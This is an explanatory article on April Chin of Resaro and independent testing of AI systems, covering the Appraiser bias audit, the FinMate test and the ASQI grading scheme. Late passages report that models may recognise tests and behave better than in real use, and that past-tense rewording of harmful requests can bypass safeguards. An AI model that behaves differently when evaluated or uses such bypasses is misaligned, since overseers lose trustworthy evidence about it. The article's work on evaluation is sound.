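# April Chin on Independent Testing of AI Systems

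## April Chin's case for independent testing

April Chin is co-CEO of Resaro, which has headquarters in Singapore and Munich and tests AI systems for the organisations that build or buy them. This work is called AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets the expectations of those who depend on it. Chin argues that principles for responsible AI have little effect until somebody turns them into tests, and that good test evidence helps organisations adopt AI faster. Her public statements on this are few and short, and Resaro sells the service she recommends.

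### Career

According to *Speaker*, her biography for Singapore International Cyber Week, Chin spent over a decade in the Administrative Service, the corps from which Singapore draws its civil service leaders. She began working on responsible AI in 2019 at BasisAI, a Singapore start-up that sold a platform for building and running machine-learning models.

That biography omits one employer. Techzi's *Ex-Temasek Execs Join AI Safety Startup Resaro.ai*, an undated newsletter item, reports that Chin joined Resaro from Aicadium, an AI company that had bought BasisAI. Aicadium belonged to Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, which founded it in 2021 (Temasek, 2025). The records of a policy trial called Open Loop fit this account. In February 2021, BasisAI (2021) announced its work as the trial's technical partner. By the time Andrade (2022) wrote up the results in *AI Transparency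 & Explainability*, Aicadium had taken over that role, and Andrade thanked Chin among its staff. Chin seems to have moved to Aicadium mainly because it bought BasisAI.

Resaro was founded in 2023, according to *Resaro*, its company directory entry on Built In Singapore. Techzi names Liu Feng Yuan, formerly chief executive of BasisAI, as a co-founder. In *Welcome address by Chia Song Hwee, Deputy CEO of Temasek*, Chia (2025) credits Temasek with setting up the company. Chin was at first CEO for Singapore only. In 2025 the company opened its Munich office and brought in Olly Salzmann as CEO for Germany (Resaro, 2025). Chin still had the Singapore title in February of that year, but *Opening note by April Chin, Co-CEO of Resaro* (Chin, 2025), which introduces the report of a forum held in May, lists her as co-CEO. Salzmann is now co-CEO as well.

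### What there is to test

Suppose a bank buys an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about loans. The vendor that built it is the developer, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. Third-party testing is testing by an organisation that neither built the system nor uses it. The vendor's own tests before the sale therefore do not qualify. Checks by the bank's staff do not qualify either, although they are independent of the vendor.

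The loan assistant contains a language model, often one that the vendor licenses from a larger company. The vendor has added standing instructions (prompts), a store of documents and safeguards that block certain answers. AI companies usually advertise models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks performed under controlled conditions. These scores are of little use in judging the loan assistant, because much of what can go wrong depends on the parts the vendor added.

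Many products of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up documents and then writes its answer from them. Either stage can fail. The search may return last year's loan terms, in which case the model repeats a wrong figure. Or the search may find the right document and the model may still quote an interest rate that isn't in it. The second failure is a hallucination, output that is made up or unsupported by the information the system was given. Finding both kinds of failure takes application-level testing, which means testing the whole product in its intended use, with the bank's documents and the sort of questions its customers ask.

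### From principles to tests

In the forum note, Chin recalls her first AI testing framework, which she worked on five years earlier with data scientists and engineers. The goal was to make governance frameworks "executable", so that a technical team could carry them out. The work went badly enough that she compares it to "Let's Call the Whole Thing Off", the song about two people who pronounce the same words differently. In her example, one side asks for an interpretable model, the other replies that the model is already interpretable, and soon both are asking what the word means. Chin thinks both sides want AI that is innovative and trustworthy, but that present systems and ways of thinking are poorly designed to deliver it. She wants assurance to connect technical, business and governance staff. The note leaves mostly implicit how testing would help, but to write a test for "interpretable",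 the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as passing.

Open Loop offers some evidence that the problem is real. Meta designed the trial and ran it from April 2020 to March 2021 with Singapore's data protection commission and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body behind the country's AI testing programmes. Twelve organisations, including Meta, tried to follow Singapore's guidance on explaining AI decisions. Andrade reports that they found the text clear and even pleasant to read, but had difficulty knowing whether they had complied. One participant complained that "there was no yardstick for companies to use" for judging what qualifies as ethical AI, and another asked whether there were any accepted quantitative indicators for explainability, transparency and fairness. Twelve willing participants are a small sample, and the trial's sponsors had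 an interest in finding the guidance useful. Still, the participants were trying to apply an actual policy to actual products, and they made the same complaint as Chin.

Aicadium, interviewed for the same write-up, recommended translating principles into metrics that data scientists, business owners and risk managers could all apply. The interview does not name Chin. Her colleague Liu had made a similar point while running BasisAI. In KrASIA's *Feng Yuan Liu on AI governance*, he says a policymaker's rule might as well be in a foreign language to engineers. IAPP's *April Chin* lists a talk she gave at a privacy conference in 2022, "Operationalising AI Governance in Organisations". The argument is therefore older than Resaro and was not invented to sell its tests. But BasisAI also had a commercial interest in measurable principles, because its platform had fairness and compliance scores built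 in.

A test may not be able to settle the kind of dispute Chin describes. The Open Loop participants had to state the audience, context, purpose and content of every explanation they designed. A regulator running an investigation and a customer making a complaint need different explanations, and several companies warned that a full account of an algorithm's logic could leave an ordinary user more confused than before. One also pointed out that simple models such as decision trees can show their steps but perform worse than opaque ones. In such cases the two sides want different things, so choosing a metric means choosing between them.

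Chin comes close to granting this. She insists that "a potato is a potato" however one says it, yet a few paragraphs later she describes the forum as a place to learn why people differ in their values, priorities, assumptions and risk appetites. A test can reveal the disagreement early, while it is still easy to resolve, but somebody must then decide. Aicadium's own example was the threshold for fairness. A bank can use a tool to compute the number, but the tool cannot determine how much unfairness is too much.

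### Whose expectations count

In November 2025 the podcast ragTech challenged Chin to define AI assurance without the words "safety", "alignment", "monitoring", "governance" or "risk". She said it means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI solution meets its stakeholders' expectations (*Demystifying AI Assurance*, 2025). The forum note defines assurance more conventionally, as giving confidence that a system functions as intended.

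The newer definition is more demanding, even though the game forced its wording. A loan assistant can work exactly as its vendor intended and still be useless to the staff who rely on it. If the standard is what stakeholders expect, people who cannot read code help decide what the tester measures. ragTech lists three groups that Resaro serves: operators, who use the system in their daily work; engineers, who build it; and practitioners, who are responsible for proper use and compliance. Chin said operators and practitioners want a system that delivers results and stays within its guardrails, but they usually lack technical training. She offered Resaro's AI Solutions Quality Index as a way for them to state what they want. The index grades systems on indicators they can understand. It is not enough, she said, to "just communicate your expectation and hope".

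All three groups work for the organisations that make or run the system. A borrower who gets the wrong interest rate from the assistant belongs to none of them. The word "stakeholders" could include that borrower, but in practice, whether the borrower's interest is considered depends on the compliance staff. If they overlook it, a system can satisfy everyone Resaro consulted and still do harm.

ragTech also asked whether Resaro uses AI in its own work. It does: models grade the outputs of other models and generate artificial test data. But in the end, Chin added, confidence rests on people: subject experts and technical staff who know the work and are "passionate about integrity". This is a sensible position. A grading model can score thousands of answers in an afternoon, but it may share the blind spots of the model it grades, and it takes somebody who knows lending to notice that its idea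 of a correct answer is wrong. The argument favours skilled people wherever they happen to work, however. The bank already employs people who know lending, and an outside tester would have to hire or borrow them.

### Does evidence speed adoption?

Chin made her claim about adoption in February 2025, when Resaro joined the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a Singapore programme that brings testing firms together with companies that use generative AI. In Lianhe Zaobao's *Resaro joins Global AI Assurance Pilot by AI Verify Foundation in Singapore* (2025), a newspaper article that Resaro translated from Mandarin, she says the aim is "to accelerate AI adoption" by giving organisations technical evidence on the performance, safety and security of their applications. She also says the pilot gives Resaro access to a broader market.

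The reasoning is plausible. A manager who cannot tell whether a system is safe will tend to leave it in the trial stage, and evidence can end the doubt. But Chin was stating an aim at the start of a programme, before it had any results. If testing shows that the loan assistant misquotes one rate in twenty, the right response is to hold it back. Good testing will therefore delay some systems, and "faster adoption" fairly describes its effect only on those that turn out to work.

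Others who argued for testing on the same occasions gave examples that apply whether or not the tester is independent. At the May 2025 forum, Chia cited Apple's butterfly keyboard, a thin design introduced in 2015 that failed on contact with dust and led to lawsuits and a costly redesign. Better tests before release might have prevented this, and Apple could have run them itself. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that a large language model is like a very smart intern with a drinking problem, whose work somebody has to check. An intern's employer normally does that checking.

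### Inside or outside

Nearly everything in Chin's case so far supports testing in general, and some of it even favours in-house testing. In an announcement from 2024 or later, Chin told Resaro that open-source testing tools help in "levelling the playing field" for AI companies. Resaro has since released such a tool for developers to run on their own systems. The commercial platform described in Resaro's *AI Testing and Continuous Validation* likewise lets a customer's engineers choose the metrics, set the pass marks and run the tests on their own laptops. However good these products are, a customer who uses them alone is testing its own system.

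The case for an outside tester has to rest on incentives and credibility. A vendor wants to make a sale and a project team wants to launch, so even when they are honest, both may test what they expect to work. Their results also have to convince people who did not see the testing, such as a board, a regulator or a customer, and those people have reason to discount an interested party's report on itself. Resaro (2026) adds that deployers typically choose products based on vendors' benchmark scores and demonstrations, which do not reliably predict performance in operation.

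One objection to independent testing is that in-house teams know the system better. The developer has the training data, the logs and the history of past failures, and can rerun a test every time the code changes. An outsider often sees one version for a few weeks, with whatever access the client allows, and may miss a fault that any engineer on the project could have named. The objection is strong when the goal is to find and fix faults. It is weaker for a deployer that bought its system, because the bank in the example cannot see inside the vendor's model either. But the bank knows its customers and has no stake in the vendor's sale. If it also has staff who can design a test, it may need a third party only to persuade others.

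An outside assessor's report is persuasive only if the assessor is independent and has seen enough evidence. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) sets out standards for meeting these conditions. She runs Schellman, which also sells AI assurance, so her standards suit established firms like her own, but they are specific enough to apply. Assessors need access to sufficient evidence and the freedom to report bad news. Readers need to know what the assessor left out, since they can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Assessors should disclose commercial relationships before they start. If a firm helped design the safeguards it is examining, its objectivity deserves scrutiny.

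The last two points are relevant to Resaro. Temasek established both Resaro and Temus, a digital services company, and the two became partners. Temus designs clients' AI governance, and Resaro evaluates the systems as an independent third party. A buyer who reads a Resaro report on a Temus project should know that the two companies have a common parent. In the partnership announcement, Chin said Resaro's role is "to ensure that AI solutions meet the highest standards". Taken literally, that goes beyond a tester's role, which is to report whether a system meets a standard. A tester that also helps the system meet the standard is partly evaluating its own work. Temus said the partnership was about building trust into AI during development, not auditing it afterward. Testing during development probably catches more faults, but it also makes the tester somewhat less independent of the project.

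### Four conditions for credible testing

Chin has also appeared with the government side, in a fifteen-minute talk at the Asia Tech x Singapore summit with Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion and IMDA's Lee Wan Sie. The organisers' abstract, ATxSG's *Tech Talk*, describes testing as credible when it is context-specific, transparent, independently verifiable and regularly updated. These are not Chin's words, and the abstract presents the talk as Lee's. The talk was probably part of the 2026 summit, which Informa's speaker page *Professor Simon Chesterman* dates to 20 and 21 May. The programme lists Lee as executive director of the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary for AI testing. Someone else held that post when Resaro announced its work with the foundation.

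Context-specific testing is the same as application-level testing, and it favours whoever knows the use best, which is often the deployer. Transparency means that readers can see the method and its limits, though publishing every question makes it easier for vendors to tune their systems to the test. The third condition, independent verifiability, means that somebody else could repeat the test and check the result. A vendor can meet this condition by releasing its test data and scoring rules, while an outside firm fails it by keeping its method secret.

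A single report before launch fails the condition of regular updating, whoever writes it, because vendors change their models and attackers find new methods. Desai points to one answer, a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. An in-house team can rerun its tests with each new release, but a deployer that relies on an outside tester has to keep paying for retests.

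## How Resaro tests an AI application

Two of Resaro's tests have public accounts detailed enough to follow step by step. In 2024 the company looked for gender and racial bias in Appraiser, a tool that drafts student testimonials for teachers in Singapore. In 2025 it tested FinMate, an assistant for money laundering investigators. Each account comes partly from the organisation that built the product.

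### Appraiser: the risk and the data

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built Appraiser with the Ministry of Education to help teachers write the testimonials students need for university and scholarship applications. A teacher enters a student's achievements and some draft descriptions, and a language model writes a first draft. The teacher then edits the draft, and the school's heads approve it. Apolitical's *Student Learning Space*, a case study written with AI assistance, reports that more than 4,000 teachers had used Appraiser for over 40,000 testimonials by early 2025. In January 2026, the ministry's *Supporting Teachers' Well-Being and Recalibrating Their Work* still listed Appraiser among the AI tools that save teachers time.

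GovTech worried that the model might describe equally good students differently. Teachers tell Appraiser a student's gender so that it uses the right pronouns. They don't tell it the student's race, but a name can suggest both. GovTech's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials* cites research on reference letters for trainee doctors, in which writers often called women "delightful" or "compassionate" and men "leaders" or "exceptional". Language models learn from large numbers of such documents, and other researchers had already found gender bias in reference letters written by GPT-4 and Llama models.

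To isolate the effect of a name, Resaro and GovTech invented student profiles from different combinations of personal qualities, co-curricular activities and academic results. They gave each profile one of eight names, each signalling a gender and an ethnic group (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Eurasian). Appraiser then produced 3,520 testimonials, or 440 per name if the split was even.

### Measuring bias with a regression

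The testers gave every testimonial nine scores. One language classifier rated how positive the text was, and another rated how formal each sentence was. For the other seven scores, the testers sorted adjectives into categories taken from earlier research on how people stereotype men and women. Four categories covered independence, assertiveness and two kinds of competence, leadership and instrumental. The other three covered sociability, emotional sensitivity and concern for others. Each score was that category's share of the adjectives in the testimonial. A text with 20 adjectives, three of them about concern for others, would score 15% in that category.

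They analysed each score with a regression, which estimates how much one input changes a result when the other inputs stay the same. The model they describe has roughly this form:

score = a + b₁·Female + b₂·Malay + b₃·Indian + b₄·Eurasian + c·X + e

"Female" is 1 for a female name and 0 for a male one, and the three ethnic variables work the same way. A Chinese male name has 0 for all four, so it is the baseline, and a and the student's record determine its average. X is that record (qualities, activities and results), c measures its effects, and e is the remaining variation. If b₂ were 2 in the regression for leadership adjectives, a Malay name would raise the share of those adjectives by two percentage points over a Chinese name, for students of the same gender with the same record.

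GovTech reports no statistically significant differences by gender or race on any of the nine scores. The testers also checked whether the effect of ethnicity differed between male and female names, and again found nothing significant. Most of the variation came from the students' records. For example, when the teacher's input described a student as competitive, the draft contained more adjectives about assertiveness, as it should.

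### What the null result shows

GovTech concluded that "Appraiser does not produce biased testimonials", which is stronger than the evidence allows. A difference is significant at the 5% level if, assuming names have no effect, chance would produce one at least that large less than one time in 20. If a difference misses this threshold, names may have no effect, or they may have one too small for the test to detect. A conventional significance test can count against the hypothesis of no effect but not in its favour, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*.

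An equivalence test would have supported a firmer conclusion. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes how a researcher decides how small a difference must be to have no practical importance, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. GovTech argued something similar informally, reporting that where there was a "weak statistical difference" the actual gap was negligible, but it gave no threshold for "negligible". The sample was large, though. If it was split evenly, 1,760 testimonials per gender would give about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation, so a large gender gap between these particular names is unlikely.

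Nine scores with four gender and race coefficients each make 36 tests. Even if Appraiser were perfectly fair, an average of 1.8 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so one or two significant results would have been weak evidence of bias.

A more serious weakness is that the test used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity. If the Malay female name had produced warmer testimonials, nobody could have told whether the cause was ethnicity, gender or something peculiar to that name. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) found that six models' choices between American first names varied with the names' popularity and the age they suggested, as well as with gender and race. Such effects could create a false difference between groups or hide a real one. Generating more testimonials with the same eight names would measure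 the effects of those names more precisely but reveal little more about the groups.

Longer lists of names would largely solve this. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that three American lists with 50 names per group changed models' answers in almost identical ways, with a correlation of about 0.99. But when the researchers signaled race through dialect or an explicit label instead of a name, the gap between Black and White users changed in size and sometimes in direction.

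A name swap can also miss bias that enters through the rest of a student's record. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of hiring in Singapore with a GovTech co-author, points out that languages, co-curricular activities and hobbies can reveal a person's background even after an employer removes the name. Appraiser's regression held activities constant, so if the model undervalued an activity popular with Malay students, the regression would attribute the lower score to the activity and find no racial bias.

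A more recent audit shows how to make a null result more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, with five name pairs for each combination of race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. To find out what their method could detect, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.05 or 0.10. Readers therefore know roughly how much bias the audit could have missed, whereas GovTech's readers have no such figure.

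### Problems the regression did not look for

The testers also read a sample of the testimonials and found faults that none of the nine scores measured. A small proportion contained hallucinations, including imagined qualities and unsupported inferences about a student's character. The model also handled local terms poorly. For example, it might not identify EAGLES as a Singapore award for achievement, leadership and service.

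GovTech did not consider the hallucinations a significant obstacle to release, because it expected teachers to catch them when editing the drafts. Teachers would plausibly catch an invented prize, but a flattering phrase such as "natural mediator" is easier to miss, especially for a teacher with dozens of testimonials to finish. The audit did not test how well teachers spot such errors. *Resaro’s Bias Audit*, an entry in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques, states that product design and guardrails later addressed both problems, but gives no error rates from before or after the changes.

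### GovTech's current test

GovTech now applies the same fairness test to many models. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, which the agency last ran in August 2026, covers 79 models and measures three things:

| Measure | Test | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 50 prompts with Singaporean language and context, across four kinds of chatbot | 87% |
| Handling questions the documents cannot answer | 331 questions on government policy, with the answer removed from the source material | 58% |
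| Fairness of testimonials | 3,520 profiles with names signalling two genders and four ethnic groups | 0.275 (lower is fairer) |

The fairness score comes from the largest statistically significant coefficient for gender or ethnicity. The 48 models with a fairness score on the leaderboard range from 0.0003 to 0.9223, so none scored zero. On its face, this supports the Appraiser audit, because a method that finds differences in so many other models could probably have found them in Appraiser.

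But chance could produce many of these scores. If the 36 tests were independent, a perfectly fair model would have an 84% chance of at least one significant coefficient, and the Bench reports the largest. GovTech's description of the scoring mentions no correction for this. It also doesn't give the units, so a reader cannot tell whether a difference of 0.275 is large or trivial. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is fair.

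The Bench also tests models, not Appraiser. An earlier version, GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark*, calls its tests "application-level" because they imitate real uses, but a full application-level test would include the product's own safeguards and input forms. GovTech's *Fairness Testing in GenAI* recommends adapting fairness tests to one's own application instead of relying on open-source benchmarks.

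### FinMate: accuracy and misuse

Tookitaki sells banks and other financial companies software that raises an alert when a customer or transaction looks suspicious. Its FinMate tool helps investigators handle those alerts. One part writes a summary of the case, which Tookitaki calls a narrative, and the other is a chatbot that answers questions by looking up internal data. Resaro tested both parts under the Global AI Assurance Pilot, and the AI Verify Foundation published the case study.

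Because FinMate runs inside a company for trusted staff, Tookitaki and Resaro concentrated on two risks. A wrong amount or name in a narrative could lead an investigator to close a case that should stay open. An employee could also misuse the chatbot, for example by asking for another customer's personal information or for tips on getting alerts closed automatically.

They had no real client data, so they built artificial cases whose correct facts they knew. The 400 narrative samples consisted of:

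- 200 in English, chosen to include alerts involving few people (two or fewer), some (three or four) and many (five or more)
- 100 in Mandarin
- 100 with deliberately corrupted data, such as misspelt names, wrongly formatted dates, nonsense in empty fields and negative ages

Resaro sent the chatbot another 300 queries that covered every tool it could use. Some contained typing errors or colloquial language. For the misuse tests, Resaro collected requests that violate standard anti-money-laundering policies, generated variations of them, and checked automatically whether the chatbot refused.

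To check accuracy, Resaro used a language model to extract the key facts from each response and software to compare them with the ground truth. The software used simple rules to check values such as amounts and dates, and a measure of text similarity to match facts that were worded differently. FinMate's answers had no consistent structure, so Resaro had to write custom code to find the facts in them.

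Resaro spent about 120 hours on the test and Tookitaki about 30. Computing cost roughly 290 Singapore dollars. Hewlett Packard Enterprise gave free access to language models, which would have added about six dollars at market prices. Skilled labour was therefore almost the whole cost. Much of that labour went into setting up the platform, preparing documents and writing code, and a tester could reuse some of this work for a later version.

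### Precision, recall and faithfulness

The accuracy tests used three measures. Precision is the share of facts in the output that are correct. Recall is the share of facts in the ground truth that the output includes. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the output that are supported by the information given to the system.

In an invented example, an alert contains five facts: the customer's name, a transfer of $48,000, the date 3 March, the destination country and the reason for the alert. The narrative gives the name, amount and reason correctly, but gives the date as 5 March and omits the country. Three of its four facts are correct, so precision is 75%. It includes three of the alert's five facts, so recall is 60%.

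Faithfulness depends on where the wrong date came from. If the system looked up the correct record and the model wrote 5 March anyway, the date is a hallucination and faithfulness is 75%. If the system looked up an outdated record that already contained 5 March, faithfulness is 100%, even though the date is wrong. An engineer would fix the two faults differently.

Working with IMDA and Singapore Airlines, Resaro used the same measures to test a search assistant for the airline's public website. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a set of 2,800 questions, about two-thirds of them fully synthetic. The partners acknowledge that the method treats every claim as equally important. In the FinMate example, leaving out the reason for the alert would lower recall no more than leaving out the country, though an investigator would need the reason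 far more. The partners also recommend asking each question several times in future tests, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

### No published scores

The FinMate case study contains methods, costs and lessons but no results. It gives no figure for precision, recall, faithfulness or the share of misuse queries that FinMate refused. The account of the Singapore Airlines test gives no scores either.

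Even so, Resaro (2025) announced that the FinMate test had helped to catch hallucinations and "confirm governance controls were airtight". No test of this size could establish that. Even if all 300 chatbot queries had been attempts at misuse and FinMate had refused every one, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. Only some of the queries were attempts at misuse, so the evidence is weaker than that. A dishonest employee can also keep rewording a request until one version works.

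The announcement does not say how many hallucinations the test caught or whether Tookitaki fixed them, and a vendor has a reason not to publish its error rate. Tookitaki's chief executive, Abhishek Chatterjee, credited Resaro with improving the company's testing practices and the product's resilience. His praise is some evidence that the work was useful to the developer, but an outsider cannot use it to judge whether FinMate is accurate enough.

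More usefully, Resaro found in its testing that the same language model could pass or fail hallucination tests in different systems, depending on the structure of the prompt and the context of use. This is a reason to test at the application level. Resaro gives no figures for this finding either, but it is plausible, because a prompt that tells a model to answer only from the case file leaves less room for invention than one that asks for a complete and confident summary.

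### What tests before launch can miss

Test results apply only to the version tested. *Resaro's Bias Audit* recommends regular audits because the underlying model and the students can both change. The wide range of fairness scores on GovTech's Bench suggests that replacing the model could matter a great deal. Appraiser uses OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Apolitical, and OpenAI often replaces the models behind it. FinMate ran on Nvidia's version of Llama 3.1 during its test, so a bank that uses it with another model would need new results. To catch changes in what users ask, Resaro and its partners in the airline study suggest collecting the real queries that differ most from the original test data, writing correct answers to them, and comparing the system's answers with those.

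Real users may also behave differently from invented ones. Appraiser's testers gave male and female students the same descriptions, but a teacher's own descriptions may call girls caring and boys ambitious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between test results and real-world performance an "evaluation gap". One study it cites found that medical models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Another found that putting a harmful request in the past tense could bypass a model's safeguards. FinMate's misuse tests included variations on known requests, but no list can cover every wording that an employee might try.

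Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and has made testing before release less reliable. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The researchers did not measure whether models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test.

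How much this matters depends on the test's design. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers called it a fairness or bias test. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% did. Appraiser's model saw one student at a time, so a request in the audit probably looked much like a teacher's. FinMate's misuse queries and corrupted records stood out more. There is no evidence that FinMate behaved differently because of them, but a bank could check by searching its logs for real requests that the chatbot should have refused.

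## From test results to a buying decision

Suppose a test finds that the bank's documents support 92% of the claims in a loan assistant's answers. The manager who has to approve the purchase still doesn't know whether 92% is good, whether a rival product would do better, or whether some other weakness matters more. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, published in May 2026, proposes turning such results into grades that the manager can read, and letting the manager set the minimum. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups. The report is part of its series on AI assurance, but Resaro led the writing, and the recommended method is Resaro's own.

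### What a buyer can find out

Resaro argues that demonstrations and benchmark scores are poor guides to performance in use, and that this hurts good vendors as well as buyers. If one vendor spends a year making its assistant reliable and another spends the year polishing its demonstration, a buyer who cannot tell the products apart has no reason to pay more for the reliable one. The argument is sound in theory, but Resaro's only evidence is a reference to a growing number of incidents, and it does not count the purchases that went wrong.

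ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a 2025 report from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes organisations buying AI that struggle to write clear quality measures into requests for quotation, because there is no widely agreed way to measure an AI product's quality. Organisations that build their own AI similarly don't know when to stop testing and release it.

### The comparison with cars

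Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), Resaro's chief trust officer, compares buying AI to buying a car in *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*. A buyer asks how fast a car is, and the dealer replies that it is probably the fastest and that all the customers are happy. When the buyer asks for numbers, the dealer says "Trust me". The 2026 report adds that a dealer who would not give a stopping distance or a crash-test rating would lose the sale, but an AI vendor loses nothing by giving equally vague answers.

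The comparison shows what AI buyers lack, but cars are much easier to rate. Nearly all of them do the same job on similar roads, so one braking test is useful to millions of buyers. A chatbot about crime statistics and a program that sorts chest X-rays share no such test. A carmaker can also spread the cost of testing over every car of a given model, whereas the 120 hours Resaro spent on FinMate covered one product running on one language model. A car's brakes stay much the same after the sale, while an AI vendor can replace the underlying model overnight. Resaro concedes the main difference, that "there is no universal AI equivalent of stopping distance", and notes that car ratings took decades of work by regulators, standards bodies and independent testers.

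Partnership on AI and Resaro attribute the lack of AI ratings to six difficulties, most of which follow from one another. The people who must agree on a purchase use the same words differently, as Chin also found. For example, engineers may take "explainability" to mean a map of the pixels that influenced a model's answer, while compliance staff want reasons they can give to a customer. Even if they agree on a meaning, the right measurement depends on the product. Testing fairness may involve checking for biased language in a chatbot, but comparing error rates across groups of people in an image-recognition system.

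Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every system the same tasks, but they leave out much of what happens in real use. Resaro gives the example of a medical transcription tool that does well on studio recordings and then has to handle accents, background noise and interrupted sentences. Testing each product in its own setting would be more informative, but it is expensive. Large organisations can afford it and small ones usually can't, even though they are less able to absorb a failure. A buyer who pays for such tests must still decide how well the product needs to perform. A tool that transcribes medical notes, for example, has to make fewer errors than one that takes minutes at meetings.

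The last difficulty is the belief that making a system more trustworthy makes it perform worse. Resaro replies that a reliable system is one that performs well consistently, which is fair. But it overstates this by calling trustworthiness and performance "the same thing", having already conceded that accuracy and explainability can conflict. A chatbot that refuses more of the doubtful questions becomes safer but less useful. ASQI normally has about fifteen grades, whereas a buyer would need only one if trustworthiness and performance were the same.

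### How ASQI produces grades

An ASQI assessment begins with the intended use: what the system is for, who will use it and under what conditions. The assessors then identify two or three core tasks, such as finding the right document and answering from it. Where possible, they take the task descriptions from catalogues that standards bodies are drawing up, so that they can reuse an indicator when another product performs the same task. This reuse is Resaro's main answer to the cost of testing every product separately.

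The plainly worded quality indicators come next. An indicator for the loan assistant might be how often it gives a wrong interest rate. Each indicator should measure something the others don't, which Resaro calls orthogonality. Resaro says this prevents a high grade for accuracy from hiding a low one for robustness. Reporting the two grades separately is enough to prevent that, but it doesn't make the qualities independent. Resaro's consistency test of a legal research system partly checked whether answers stayed correct after small changes to the question. A system with poor accuracy would probably do badly on that check too, so two poor grades may reflect the same fault.

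The assessors then match each indicator with tests that software can run and repeat. For example, they can check data protection by searching the system's output for personal data. Resaro wants these tests to use realistic tasks and the same configuration as the live product. Automation makes it much cheaper to test again after the vendor changes the model. But it also favours qualities that are easy to count, and a bank might care just as much about whether the assistant is tactful with a customer who has missed a payment.

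Each indicator receives a grade from A (state of the art) to E (inadequate). The buyer sets the minimum grades. Resaro suggests basing them on the intended users, the risk the buyer will tolerate, how closely people supervise the system and how well people do the same work.

The buyer can decide that a C is enough, but Resaro does not say who decides what earns a C. If the testing firm decides, the company that sells the test also controls how hard it is. If each buyer decides, the same product may get a B from one buyer and a D from another, and the grades no longer help buyers compare products across the market. Resaro describes each grade in words, so buyers can read what they are accepting, but the tester still has to attach a number to each description.

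A grade is less certain when the result is close to that number. Suppose a B requires 90% correct answers, and a system gets exactly 90% of 300 questions right. The margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the system's true performance could easily be in the C range. An A can also become outdated because the state of the art keeps improving. A system that earned an A in 2026 may deserve only a B a year later, so buyers need to know when the grade was given.

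### Why there is no overall score

Suppose the bank compares two loan assistants on three indicators, counting an A as 5 points and an E as 1:

| Indicator | System 1 | System 2 | Bank's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A (5) | B (4) | B |
| Consistency | A (5) | B (4) | C |
| Security | D (2) | B (4) | C |
| Average | 4 | 4 | none |

The averages are equal, but the bank must reject System 1 because its security grade is below the minimum. With more indicators, a single low grade lowers the average less. Fourteen As and one E average 4.7, well above the average for straight Bs, even if the E means that strangers can read customers' loan files. Resaro compares such averaging to "adding up apples and oranges" and gives no overall score.

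The bank could give security more weight. That would separate these two systems, but enough high grades elsewhere could still make up for a D. Setting a minimum grade would prevent that, but it would only rule out unsuitable products. If one of the remaining systems is more accurate and another is more secure, the bank still has to decide which advantage it values more.

### Open-source tests and a possible standard

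Developers can carry out these assessments themselves with Resaro's open-source tool. According to Resaro's *ASQI Engineer*, the software runs each test in a container, a sealed package that works the same way on different computers, and scores the results automatically. It focuses on chatbots for now. Organisations can also use it to run indexes they have created, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *Resaro AI Solutions Quality Index Engineer (ASQI Engineer)*. A bank could therefore write its own score card, which maps test results to grades, and publish it so that others could at least see the grade boundaries.

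The code is on GitHub at asqi-engineer/asqi-engineer. According to *asqi-engineer*, a Good First Issue listing for people who want to contribute to open-source projects, the repository was last changed on 3 June 2026 and had 60 stars (users' bookmarks) and 13 copies made by other developers. The project was evidently active but small, though companies may use it without leaving a public trace.

Open tests are easier for outsiders to check, but also easier for vendors to practise on. Resaro criticises benchmarks by citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The same would happen to ASQI if large contracts depended on its grades. Even car tests have this weakness. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

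Resaro's answer is to use realistic tests and keep revising the methods. This could work well if the tester writes new questions for every assessment. A vendor that doesn't know the questions can prepare only by making its assistant better at answering questions about loans, which is what the bank wants. But new questions cost money, and Resaro is relying on reuse to make testing affordable.

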